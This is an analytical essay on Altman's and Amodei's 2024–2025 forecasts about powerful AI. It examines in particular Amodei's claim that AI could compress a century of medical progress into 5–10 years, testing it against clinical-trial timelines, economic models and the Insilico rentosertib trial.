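# AI company leaders' dated essays on powerful AI, 2024–2025

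## Which essays are these, and what do they mean by powerful AI?

Between September 2024 and June 2025, the chief executives of two leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published essays on their personal websites about what AI would soon be able to do. People have predicted human-level machines since the early days of computing, but these predictions drew attention because both men run companies trying to build such machines and because they named years, most of them close: 2025 for software agents that do office work, 2026 at the earliest for AI smarter than Nobel Prize winners, and 2027 for useful robots. The two best-known essays are Amodei's "Machines of Loving Grace" and Altman's "The Gentle Singularity". Four shorter pieces from the same months add further dates.

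Altman's company, OpenAI, released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the start of 2025 more than 300 million people used it every week. According to the biography on his website, Amodei earned a doctorate in biophysics, did postdoctoral research at Stanford's medical school, and later led the development of the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 as OpenAI's vice president of research. After leaving, he co-founded Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, in 2021. His background in biology is relevant because the most detailed forecasts in his main essay are about medicine.

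### The essays in order

The first essay, *The Intelligence Age* (Altman, 2024), was published on 23 September 2024. It argued that deep learning (training large neural networks on data) had brought humanity to the threshold of superintelligence. Altman wrote that superintelligence might be only "a few thousand days" away, and VentureBeat also quoted him as adding that it may take longer. Two thousand days from publication is March 2030, and three thousand is December 2032.

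Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October 2024. Much of his public writing had been about the dangers of AI, but this essay describes what the world might look like if everything went right. It covers five areas: physical health, the mind, poverty, peace and government, and work. It is around ten times as long as "The Gentle Singularity" and is the only one of the six essays that tries to work out in detail how fast AI could change a particular field.

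*Reflections*, which Altman wrote in early January 2025, is mostly memoir. He looks back on two years of ChatGPT and on his dismissal by OpenAI's board in November 2023. Near the end he turns to forecasting, and writes that OpenAI is confident it knows how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it" and is beginning to aim beyond it.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones at lower cost, and the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia fell by about 17%. Amodei responded with *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), which argues for keeping American limits on chip sales to China. The date he gives for the decisive systems is part of that argument. He thinks the limits matter so much because those systems are so near.

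In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman wrote about the economics of AI and looked ahead to 2035. *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025, is the last of the six essays. In it, Altman declared that "the takeoff has started" and gave his expectations almost year by year.

| Date | Essay | What the author dates |
|---|---|---|
| 23 September 2024 | Altman, "The Intelligence Age" | Superintelligence, possibly in "a few thousand days" |
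| October 2024 | Amodei, "Machines of Loving Grace" | Powerful AI, possibly as early as 2026; then 50–100 years of biological progress within 5–10 years |
| 5 January 2025 | Altman, "Reflections" | The first AI agents that "join the workforce", possibly in 2025 |
| January 2025 | Amodei, "On DeepSeek and Export Controls" | AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things, most likely in 2026–2027 |
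| 9 February 2025 | Altman, "Three Observations" | By 2035, access for any one person to as much intellectual capacity as everyone had in 2025 |
| 10 June 2025 | Altman, "The Gentle Singularity" | Systems with novel insights, likely in 2026; robots that do real-world tasks, possibly in 2027; abundant intelligence and energy in the 2030s |

### AGI and superintelligence

The dates mean little without knowing what is supposed to arrive, and the two authors use different terms for it. Altman uses the common terms, including AGI (artificial general intelligence), which is roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work. TIME noted in its coverage of "Reflections" that no definition of AGI is universally accepted. Computers have beaten people at chess for decades, but nobody calls that AGI because the emphasis is on "general".

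OpenAI alone has used several definitions of AGI. Its 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In "Three Observations" (2025), Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and defined it more loosely as a system able to "tackle increasingly complex problems, at human level, in many fields". Unlike the Charter's definition, this one does not require autonomy or better-than-human performance across most of the economy, so a system could plausibly meet it years earlier. In a footnote, Altman added that he did not mean to alter the definitions that govern OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft, its partner and investor. The term had contractual consequences, which may be one reason he defined it so loosely in a blog post.

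Altman and two OpenAI co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, described superintelligence in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) as "future AI systems dramatically more capable than even AGI". This definition relies on the term AGI, so it inherits any vagueness in that term. More concretely, the three wrote in the same post that within ten years AI could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations of the day.

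### Amodei's "powerful AI"

Amodei dislikes the term AGI because he finds it imprecise and thinks it has gathered "a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He suggests "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead. He also thinks that talk of uploaded minds and space travel makes people take the whole subject less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable. His forecasts count forward from the day powerful AI exists, so he has to define it precisely.

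He defines powerful AI by a list of properties, beginning with intelligence. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. He uses "intelligence" to mean general problem-solving, which includes reasoning, learning, planning and creativity. He acknowledges that researchers disagree on whether intelligence is one thing or many, and doesn't try to settle the question.

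He writes that such a system could use every channel open to a person who works remotely, including text, audio, video, mouse and keyboard, and the internet. Through these it could order materials, direct experiments or give people instructions, all better than the most capable humans. It could work on its own to complete tasks that take hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when a sensible employee would. It would have no body, but it could control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory design new equipment for itself.

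The properties so far describe one extraordinary remote worker, and the rest concern how many there would be and how fast they would work. Training a large model takes a huge cluster of chips, which can then run copies of the model. Amodei expects millions of copies, a figure he matches to the clusters he foresaw for about 2027. Each would take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though slow software or physical processes might limit it. The speed is the least speculative item on the list because he took it from existing models, which could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in perhaps twenty. The copies could work separately on unrelated problems or collaborate as people do, with some groups specially trained for particular tasks.

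Amodei writes, "We could summarize this as a 'country of geniuses in a datacenter'", and the phrase has become better known than the list it summarizes. It is a fair summary, because he has in mind both the quality of thought and a population large enough to staff every laboratory and software firm at once. His figure for that population has varied. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter on technology and China, he spoke of 10 million people, all of them Nobel-level in every field. His January 2026 sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology*, put it at 50 million. Both numbers are compatible with the 2024 list, since a million copies running at 10 to 100 times human speed would do about as many hours of thinking as 10 to 100 million people.

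Powerful AI is clearly a higher bar than Altman's AGI in the loose sense of "Three Observations", where human level in many fields is enough. It is also a higher bar than AGI in the Charter, which doesn't mention Nobel Prize winners or millions of copies. It is harder to say whether powerful AI amounts to superintelligence, because any one copy might be only somewhat better than the best living specialist, while the whole country of them would have abilities that no human institution has. It seems safest to place powerful AI above AGI and at the lower edge of superintelligence, and not to treat a date given for one as a date for another.

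Even Amodei's own wording varies slightly. In the DeepSeek essay, he gives a date for AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". He evidently means the same kind of system as before, because he equates it with his "countries of geniuses", now plural because he is asking whether China will have one too. Taken literally, though, this wording sets a lower bar for depth than the Nobel standard and a higher one for breadth, since it covers "almost all things" rather than most relevant fields.

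### Arrival dates and conditional forecasts

The essays contain two sorts of dated claim that are easy to confuse. One is an arrival date, which is the year when a capability will or could exist. For example, Amodei writes that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026", and Altman writes that robots able to do real-world tasks may appear in 2027. To check an arrival date, a reader needs only the current date and an agreed description of the capability.

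Amodei's central claim about medicine is a conditional forecast. He predicts that once powerful AI exists, progress that would otherwise take biologists the next 50 to 100 years will take 5 to 10. He reasons that a few key discoveries drive the field and that more intelligence would speed those up. The 5 to 10 years start when powerful AI arrives, so the forecast can't be judged early or late until then.

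In "Machines of Loving Grace", Amodei explicitly sets aside the question of when powerful AI will come, or if it will come at all, as a huge topic that could fill another essay. He assumes it will arrive "reasonably soon", and nearly everything after that point in the essay is conditional on its arrival. But in one sentence he adds the time until powerful AI arrives to the time the advances would take afterwards. After listing the medical advances he hopes for, including the elimination of most cancer and a doubling of the human lifespan, he asks the reader to imagine the world "if all of it is achieved 7-12 years from now", and notes in brackets that this would fit "an aggressive AI timeline".

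Amodei was writing in October 2024, and his earliest date for powerful AI was 2026, about two years away. Adding the 5 to 10 years he allows for the compressed century of biology gives a total of 7 to 12 years, or roughly 2031 to 2036. If powerful AI arrives in 2030 instead, the same medical forecast points to 2035–2040. His forecast of an end to most disease by the mid-2030s therefore depends on powerful AI arriving around 2026. Either part of the forecast could also be wrong without the other. Powerful AI might arrive on time but medicine still advance slowly, because human trials take years whoever designs them, or powerful AI might arrive a decade late and the 5 to 10 years still prove right.

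Altman mostly gives dates for when he expects advances to arrive. When he makes a conditional prediction, he tends not to include a timeline. For example, he writes that if AI lets researchers do a decade's work in a year, or in a month, then progress will "obviously be quite different", but he does not say how many years after that point any particular result would follow.

### What AI could do when the essays appeared

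In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step before it answers. Models scored well on tests of knowledge, but VentureBeat observed that people mainly used them to assist human workers. The outstanding success in science was AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins and won its creators a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that the new reasoning training brought large gains on "select, objectively measurable tasks" such as mathematics and competitive programming, and that companies had barely begun to scale it up. A month later Altman wrote that OpenAI was only "starting to roll out" agents, and he asked readers to imagine a program that could handle a couple of days' work by a fairly junior software engineer.

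Autonomy is perhaps the clearest measure of how far existing systems were from powerful AI, which has to work alone for up to weeks at a time. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that AI had become able to do tasks that take people several hours only since his 2024 essay. He cited an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 could do tasks that take people about four hours, succeeding half the time. In June 2025, Altman pointed to agents doing "real cognitive work" and to scientists who called themselves two or three times more productive, but he noted that robots were not yet walking the streets and that people still died of disease. His nearest forecast was that systems with novel insights would arrive in 2026, which began less than seven months after he published it. Amodei's furthest forecast, on medicine, extended up to twelve years ahead.

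## How does Amodei get from powerful AI to a century of medicine in ten years?

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of medical progress in 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". The forecast combines an estimate of how much faster research would go with a guess about what an ordinary century of research would bring. He argues for the speed-up at some length, but his picture of the ordinary century mostly extends 20th-century trends. He warns that the resulting list of cures follows no rigorous method and will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

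### Marginal returns to intelligence

Amodei thinks superior intelligence would speed up science considerably, because he can think of hundreds of problems on which a large group of very smart people would make fast progress. But he rejects the idea that it would solve every scientific problem within days, because someone still has to build the hardware and wait for the experiments.

Amodei borrows a concept from economics, the marginal return to labour, which is the extra output from one more worker when everything else stays fixed. In an air force with no spare planes, the marginal return to pilots is close to zero. He proposes to examine the marginal returns to intelligence in the same way, by asking how much being smarter helps with a particular task, how soon it helps, and what gets in the way once intelligence is plentiful.

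Amodei lists five things that could limit what powerful AI achieves. The first is the speed of the outside world. Cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. The second is a lack of data. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and a superintelligent physicist might do little better until someone built a bigger accelerator. The third is that some systems are intrinsically complex. In a chaotic system, small errors grow exponentially, so even an enormous increase in computing power extends the forecast only slightly. The fourth is human constraints, such as the legal requirements on clinical trials and people's reluctance to change their habits. Amodei thinks regulation and misplaced fear have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, although both work. The fifth is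 physical laws, such as the limit set by the speed of light.

In biology, several of these obstacles make each other worse. So many chemical reactions interact in the human body that it is hard to isolate the effect of changing one. This makes the data noisy, so researchers need to run more experiments, which are slow. Cell cultures can take days or weeks, animal studies take months, and human studies often take years.

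Amodei expects these obstacles to slow AI down a lot at first but less over time, because AI could work on reducing them. For instance, it might develop cell cultures that replace some animal experiments, or help improve the trial system. He applies the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He thinks it will probably happen but will matter less than people imagine, since even a smarter AI would still have to wait for slow experimental steps, such as mice growing.

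### From one major discovery a year to ten

Amodei has in mind a virtual biologist that does everything biologists do. It would design experiments, run them through laboratory robots or tell people which ones to run, as a lab head does with graduate students, and invent new methods of measurement. Many biologists grant that AI can analyse their data but point out that it can't produce better data. Amodei says this objection misunderstands his claim.

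This distinction matters because of Amdahl's law, a rule from engineering: speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that if reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a research project, making them 100 times faster shortens the project by less than 5%. That is a fair objection to AI as a research assistant, but Amodei's virtual biologist would also do or direct most of the other 95%, so only the steps that nobody can shorten would limit the speedup.

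Amodei estimates that biology gets about one major discovery a year, and that these discoveries arguably drive more than half of the field's progress. Most of them are tools for measuring or altering living things. His examples include CRISPR, which edits genes; optogenetics, which makes a neuron fire when light shines on it; mRNA vaccines; and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors remove a patient's immune cells and reprogram them to attack a cancer. His crucial claim is that with many more talented, creative researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often. At ten a year, 5 to 10 years would produce 50 to 100 discoveries, which would otherwise take 50 to 100 years.

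He gives three reasons for thinking this. A tiny number of researchers make most of these discoveries, often the same people repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come years earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Finally, successful projects were often small and few people believed in them, so ingenuity seems to have mattered more than money.

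These reasons suggest that intelligence speeds up discovery, but they don't separate its effect from other factors. Scientists who have made one big discovery also attract better students and more funding, so repeated success may partly reflect resources. The CRISPR example is also weaker than it looks, because in the 1980s biologists had found only a strange repeating pattern in bacterial DNA. They didn't establish that it belonged to an immune system until the mid-2000s, and they then had to work out which molecules did the cutting. Smarter scientists would probably have developed CRISPR gene editing sooner, but some of those 25 years were spent on experiments that had to happen in order.

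Ten times as many major discoveries would mean ten times as much progress only if the rest of biology and medicine sped up equally. If major discoveries account for half of all progress and come ten times as often, while the other half continues at its old pace, total progress is only 5.5 times as fast. Amodei doesn't make this calculation. He assumes that the rest mostly follows from the major discoveries and would speed up with them.

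Amodei doubts that AI could bring a century of progress in one year, because too many things would have to work the first time, including animal experiments and the design of expensive equipment. Yet he is open to 1,000 years of progress in 5 to 10 years, which is also roughly a hundredfold speed-up. The two views are consistent because he thinks of the delay as a fixed number of years. Researchers have to repeat experiments a minimum number of times, and each round takes a set amount of time, but there may be almost no limit to how many projects can go through those rounds at once.

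Clinical trials are the slowest step. Amodei agrees that bureaucracy adds to the delay, but he thinks much of the delay comes from testing drugs that barely work. The average cancer drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, so researchers need huge studies to tell whether it does more good than harm. The number of patients a trial needs falls with roughly the square of the effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. Regulators also approve more effective drugs more readily. The mRNA vaccines against COVID took 9 months to win approval, and Amodei argues that 2 would have been enough. He allows about one year per drug from start to finish and a few attempts at each problem, which fits within 5 to 10 years if many drugs go through at once.

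However, the COVID vaccines could be tested faster than drugs for most other diseases. COVID spread so quickly that unvaccinated volunteers caught it within months, so researchers could soon compare infections between the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups.

### What the compressed century would contain

Amodei's predictions for physical and mental health come with more qualifications than short summaries of the essay tend to keep.

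| Area | What he predicts | His caveats |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving, drug-resistant strains may persist; worldwide eradication also depends on poverty |
| Cancer | Elimination of most cancer, with cuts of 95% or more in cases and deaths seeming possible | Probably the hardest of these diseases to destroy fully; some rare cancers may remain |
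| Genetic disease | Prevention of most of it through embryo screening, and possibly cures from a successor to CRISPR | Conditions that affect cells throughout the body may be the last to go |
| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention, perhaps by fairly simple means | Existing damage may be very hard to reverse |
| Diabetes, heart disease and most other ailments | Better treatment | No specific caveat; he thinks most are easier than cancer |
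| Control over weight, appearance and reproduction | Full individual control, which he calls "biological freedom" | Equal access is an open question |
| Lifespan | A doubling, to about 150 years | Nobody may be able to confirm it within the 5–10 years |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it, including depression, schizophrenia and addiction | He is no expert in psychiatric disease; conditions rooted in brain structure may be harder |
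| Everyday moods and abilities | Better focus, less anxiety and more frequent moments of joy or insight | Drugs that trigger such moments today often have side effects |

Amodei suggests that people who reach 150 might live long enough to benefit from later advances, and so live as long as they want, though he says this may not be biologically possible. He also expects embryo screening to prevent many mental illnesses, but says the practice would be controversial and that parents might unknowingly select against good traits, because many genes contribute to each illness. He leaves out copying a human mind into software, which he thinks will probably take longer than 10 years even with powerful AI.

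The mental-health predictions require an extra guess, which is that research would cure or prevent most mental illness within 100 years even without AI. Amodei expects progress from molecular biology, from tools that record and alter the activity of individual neurons, from behavioural treatment, and from what researchers have learned about AI itself, such as a computational mechanism they found in AI systems that others later found in the brains of mice. He concludes that AI might achieve the same result in 5 to 10 years, which holds only if a century of research without AI would have been enough.

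### Checking the arithmetic

Amodei's cancer prediction is the easiest to check because he ties it to a number. He notes that death rates have fallen by about 2% a year over the last few decades, and infers that medicine is on track to eliminate most cancer this century. He doesn't do the calculation, but a steady 2% annual fall gives a 64% cut after 50 years and an 87% cut after 100. "Most" is therefore accurate, but the 95% cut he thinks possible would take about 148 years. Doing that in ten years would require progress about 15 times faster, and doing it in five would require about 30 times. Part of the past decline came from people giving up smoking, which faster biological research wouldn't repeat. Amodei may be expecting a break from the trend, since he is especially hopeful about drugs that stop cancer at its earliest stage.

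Amodei calls a doubling of the human lifespan to 150 "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the 20th century. He is treating the trend as a doubling per century. If it is instead a gain of 35 years per century, it points to about 110. He relies on the trend even though he acknowledges that the earlier gain came mostly from preventing premature deaths, many of them in childhood, and that slowing ageing is a different problem.

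Without powerful AI, the next century of medicine might bring less progress than the last one did. OpenAI notes in a paper on biomedical research that the cost of developing a drug doubles roughly every nine years. If that continued for 50 years, developing a new drug would cost about 47 times as much as it does now. A century with less progress might be easier to compress into ten years, but doing so would achieve less.

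The speed-up is sensitive to how much of research has a fixed duration. If a tenth of the process can't go any faster and AI makes the rest ten times faster, a century of work takes 19 years, 10 for the fixed part and 9 for the rest. That is an overall speed-up of about 5.3 times. If the fixed part is a fifth, the century of work takes 28 years and the speed-up is about 3.6 times. These calculations are again not Amodei's. They fit the lower end of his range better, since 50 years of progress would take 9.5 years with a fixed tenth.

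Amodei would reply that the sums assume discoveries must happen in sequence. He thinks many major discoveries, perhaps most, don't depend on one another, so scientists could work on them at the same time. If AI allowed ten times as many projects to run at once, total output could rise tenfold even if no project finished sooner.

Running projects in parallel is a good answer to the objection that fixed delays must limit total progress, but it doesn't shorten any one sequence of experiments. If a treatment for ageing needs three successive human studies of four years each, patients will wait 12 years for it whether scientists are running one such programme or a thousand. Parallel projects also compete for laboratories, trial sites and suitable patients, and powerful AI doesn't increase the number of patients.

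### How much of research has a fixed speed?

Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues (2025), in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?*, estimate how much AI could shorten a typical laboratory project. Their example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work and 12 months of physical work, including 3 months of biological waiting that nothing can shorten. Drawing on the upper range of published results, they assume that future AI would do the mental work 100 times faster and the rest of the physical work 25 times faster. The project would then take 3.6 months, which matches the tenfold gain that Amodei predicts. Waiting would take up 83% of that time.

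The result depends heavily on those 3 months. If the biological waiting took 6 months instead, the same formula would give a project of about 6.5 months and a speed-up of 5.6. The example also contains no clinical trial. But Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately leave out the possibility of simulations replacing some experiments, one of the ways Amodei expects AI to get around the obstacles. For existing AI, they estimate a speed-up of about two.

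They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge the assumptions against projects they had led. All seven who answered the question about designing experiments thought the assumed speed-up was too high, and seven of the eight thought the same about carrying them out. One pointed out that taking blood samples from 200 people takes a definite amount of time. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would be at least a moderate limit. The sample is tiny, and the researchers were objecting to speed-ups of 25 and 100 times, so we can't tell from their answers whether they would also reject a tenfold speed-up.

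In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin F. Jones (2025) took up Amodei's phrase "marginal returns to intelligence" and built a model to measure them. In the model, research consists of many tasks. Its speed depends on what share of them AI performs, how productive AI is at those tasks, and how much the slow tasks hold back the fast ones. Jones's main examples combine the tasks using the harmonic mean, a kind of average in which the smallest values count most. If two equally important inputs start at 1 and one grows without limit, their ordinary average grows without limit, but their harmonic mean never exceeds 2.

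In these examples, machines start with half of the research tasks and a third of the spending. The greatest possible speed-up for a fixed budget is 1 ÷ (2ρ/3)², where ρ is the share of today's human tasks that people still do. If AI takes on a quarter of those tasks, ρ is 0.75, and even infinitely capable AI makes progress at most four times faster. If AI takes on 90% of them, the limit is 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take on about half.

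Jones concludes that the range of tasks AI can do matters more than how well it does them. He thinks superintelligence could greatly speed up progress in pure mathematics or software, but perhaps only modestly in drug development, where experiments make up much of the work. He also notes that extending life means overcoming many diseases at once, because the failure of a single organ system can kill. That makes doubling lifespan harder than curing any one disease.

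How much this counts against Amodei depends on who does the experiments. His virtual biologist would plan the work and instruct technicians, but unless robots take over the lab work, people will still carry it out and limit the speed-up. The strength of the bottleneck is also uncertain, because Jones takes it partly from an earlier study of hundreds of research fields that looked at differences between people in a team, not between machines. The limits also apply to a fixed budget. In the model, progress initially rises in proportion to spending, so funding more projects in parallel does help.

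Some economists doubt the premise as well. In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) contrast Amodei's forecast with economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI would raise GDP by at most 0.9% over ten years. Acemoglu left out any revolution in science because he thought one unlikely in that time. *AI in Science* argues that AI is already changing research, but that experiments and clinical trials may hold back overall productivity for a long time. It also assumes that AI will struggle to match human scientific judgement for about ten years. That assumption alone rules out powerful AI, as Amodei defines it, during those years.

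### Trials and human biology

Bringing a drug to market costs roughly $2.6 billion, and ProMarket attributes most of that to clinical trials and the failures within them, where AI has so far made almost no difference. Better drugs might not change this, according to *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, Ruxandra Teslo's early 2026 response to Amodei's interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Teslo has a doctorate in genomics and co-founded a project to make trials easier to run. She argues that people confuse a trial's chance of success with its speed. AI may well improve the chance of success, but doctors still have to recruit patients and follow them long enough to see what happens.

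Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens the bones. Rats without ovaries are an unusually good animal model for it, and about 84% of the drugs that reach Phase 3, the large final stage of testing, succeed there, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. Companies can predict fairly well which drugs will work, but they don't want to pay for the Phase 3 trials. Fractures are infrequent, so a trial typically needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

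Teslo says Amodei predicts that trials will take one year. In the transcript, Patel supposes they will take a year, while Amodei says they will go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Teslo's criticism still applies to Amodei, because his essay allows about a year per drug.

One reasonable reply to Teslo is that AI could make more trials succeed. Only about 10% of the drugs that enter human trials succeed now. If AI could raise that to nearly 100%, the same number of trials would produce almost ten times as many working drugs, even if no trial became shorter. Teslo doubts that AI can get close to that rate soon, because developers train it mostly on data from cells and animals. It needs much more data from people, which come from trials.

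The other reply is Amodei's point about large effects. A much smaller trial could detect the effect of a drug that prevented nearly every fracture than of one that prevented a third of them, so osteoporosis doesn't show that an excellent drug would cost as much to test. But this reply is weaker for diseases that develop slowly. However well a drug prevents Alzheimer's, researchers can't show that it does until enough time has passed for untreated people to develop the disease in sufficient numbers. Ageing is the extreme case, and Teslo thinks proving an effect on it directly would take decades.

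The usual way around the wait is a surrogate endpoint, an early biological sign that reliably predicts the outcome patients care about. Amodei wants a reliable marker for ageing too, and guesses that it is the most important thing missing. Teslo agrees that AI could help find such markers, but regulators also have to accept them. In osteoporosis, qualifying bone density as an endpoint took 12 years, longer than the ten years into which Amodei compresses a century of medicine. She blames scattered data, weak funding and a slow approval route, not a lack of scientific ability.

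Amodei now seems to worry about this too. He told Patel that AI would greatly speed up drug discovery and that "the pipeline will get jammed up", and he called for an approval process based on the expectation that drugs will work clearly and well. Teslo also wants reform and points to Australia, where most early trials need only an ethics committee's approval and a notice to the regulator. She has heard that these trials start about twice as fast as in the United States. The two largely agree about what should change, but if the forecast depends on regulators changing their rules within a few years, it is partly a forecast about politics, where intelligence may have much lower returns.

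### Rentosertib

Fortune (2025) reported that by September 2025, more than 200 biotechnology companies that use AI had attracted over $18 billion, and 75 of their drugs or vaccines had entered clinical trials. Investors were beginning to lose confidence. One of the most advanced of these drugs is Insilico Medicine's rentosertib, a treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. In this disease, scar tissue stiffens the lungs, and patients typically live for two to four years after diagnosis. Insilico used AI to choose the protein that the drug blocks, TNIK, and to design the molecule.

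AI saved time in the early stages. Hebenstreit and colleagues cite a reported 18 months from discovery to a candidate ready for further testing, compared with at least five to six years by the usual route. Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters in July 2026 that after this point "you're moving with the speed of traffic". The company plans a trial in which 320 patients will each take the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*). Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September 2026 and described the trial as the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI.

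| Step | Date | Time since previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Insilico identifies TNIK as a target | End of 2019 | – |
| First patient in Phase 3 | September 2026 | Nearly 7 years |
| Last patient enrols | November 2028 (planned) | 26 months |
| First results | December 2029 (planned) | 13 months |
| Application for approval | March 2030 (planned) | 3 months |
| Approval | September 2030 (hoped for) | 6 months |

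If everything goes to plan, the drug will reach the market almost 11 years after Insilico found the target, which is longer than Amodei allows for the entire compressed century. This doesn't refute his forecast, because it assumes powerful AI from the start and Insilico's software was far from that. The timetable is more useful for showing which delays powerful AI would have to remove.

Most of the delays in the final stage of a drug's development aren't biological. Of the 48 months between the first dose and approval, the last patient's treatment takes only 12, while finding the patients takes 26. AI might help find them sooner, and a trial of a drug with a larger effect would need fewer of them. If everything except the 12 months of treatment went ten times faster, the final stage would take less than 16 months. That is a threefold speed-up, but it is still longer than the single year Amodei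 allows for all the stages together.

A shorter treatment period would help further, but the earlier, smaller trial shows why researchers want a full year. The main measure in this disease is how much air a patient can forcibly breathe out. AJMC reports that within 12 weeks this rose by an average of 98.4 ml among patients on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 ml among those on placebo. But the margins of error overlapped, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver damage or diarrhoea. The investigators called for longer trials with more varied patients. Insilico had already saved some time by planning to skip a middle stage of testing in China, according to Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF*, but that was a decision about how much evidence to collect first and had little to do with AI.

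A competing drug for the same disease, Bristol Myers Squibb's admilparant, also had to go through a 52-week trial. *ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reports that about 1,255 people took part, almost four times as many as Insilico plans to enrol. In October 2026 Bristol Myers Squibb announced that 60 mg twice a day had significantly slowed the loss of lung capacity, but that the benefit from 120 mg was not statistically significant. Few people would have predicted that the higher dose would be the one to fall short, and finding out took a year of treatment in more than a thousand patients.

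## How confident is Amodei about poverty, democracy and work?

Amodei is fairly sure that powerful AI would produce new cures, and optimistic that poor countries would get many of them. He is less sure that AI would make those countries rich, and he sees no strong reason to think it would favour democracy. He says he isn't necessarily more pessimistic about work than about the other subjects, but he finds the outcome harder to predict.

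His own framework explains most of this decline. In biology the main obstacles are slow experiments and noisy data, but economic growth also depends on governments and the choices of millions of people, and in politics some of those people are opponents with their own AI. Amodei contrasts technology, which has "such obvious high returns to intelligence", with the economy, where human constraints and complexity get in the way. He doubts that AI could solve the socialist calculation problem, which is whether a central planner could gather and use all the information that market prices carry. In a footnote, he mentions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson told him companies like Walmart and Uber are starting to understand consumers better than any decentralised process could. He still doesn't think governments should hand economic policy over to AI.

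### Health and growth in poor countries

Amodei guesses that 5 to 10 years is enough for "maybe 50%" of AI-driven health benefits to reach even the poorest countries. A worldwide campaign eliminated smallpox in the 1970s, and he thinks AI could plan such campaigns better than people do. Some inventions would also be easier to distribute. A single-dose malaria vaccine would be much simpler than treating every infection, and releasing mosquitoes that can't carry the disease would avoid treating people one by one.

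The timetable is ambitious because researchers would still be inventing treatments for much of that time. A drug approved in the eighth year would have at most two years to reach the poorest patients. Amodei also doesn't explain "half of the benefits", which could mean half of the new treatments or half of the people who need them. He also suggests that poor countries should aim to end the period substantially healthier than rich countries were in 2024, which is easier to check.

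Amodei is "hopeful, though not confident" about economic growth in the developing world. In the late 20th century, several East Asian economies grew by about 10% a year, which he credits to a few good decisions by their planners, such as promoting exports. He thinks AI advisers might match or beat that. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year across the developing world, half from better economic decisions and half from the natural spread of new technology. He writes that this would bring sub-Saharan Africa, where GDP per head was about $2,000, to China's level in 5 to 10 years.

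Amodei doesn't show the calculation, but it is easy to do. The table starts from his $2,000 a head.

| Assumption | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| GDP per head grows 20% a year | $5,000 | $12,400 |
| Total GDP grows 20% a year, population 2.5% | $4,400 | $9,700 |
| GDP per head grows 10% a year, the East Asian rate | $3,200 | $5,200 |

China's GDP per head was about $13,000 in 2024. Sub-Saharan Africa would come close to that only at the end of the ten years, and only if Amodei means 20% growth per person. If he means growth of the whole economy, as "GDP growth" usually does, the region would take about 12 years to reach China's 2024 level.

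He adds that the same growth would lift much of the rest of the developing world above the American level of GDP per person, about $75,000. A country would have to start at about $12,100 to reach that level in ten years. China is roughly at that starting point, but India, at around $2,500, would reach only about $15,500.

The bigger difficulty is the growth rate, which is twice what the East Asian economies achieved. Amodei stresses that it is a goal and wouldn't happen by default. Corruption and poverty reinforce each other, governments may not want advice from AI, and people may refuse treatments they distrust. Automation could also stop poor countries from following East Asia, which began by exporting goods made with cheap labour. Amodei acknowledges this problem for countries that haven't yet industrialised, and leaves it to economists and policymakers. In his January 2026 sequel, however,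 he recalled suggesting that growth of 10–20% a year "may be possible", and didn't mention that the figure had been a dream scenario for poor countries.

### Why AI might not favour democracy

Amodei sees no built-in tendency for AI to advance peace or democracy, mainly because much of what it adds for one side in a conflict may cancel what it adds for the other. A better medicine can help everyone who takes it, but high returns to intelligence don't determine who wins a conflict. If anything, he thinks AI might help autocrats more, because it could greatly improve propaganda and surveillance. In the sequel he added that autocrats have so far needed people to carry out their orders, and that people sometimes refuse. Autonomous weapons and AI surveillance would remove that limit.

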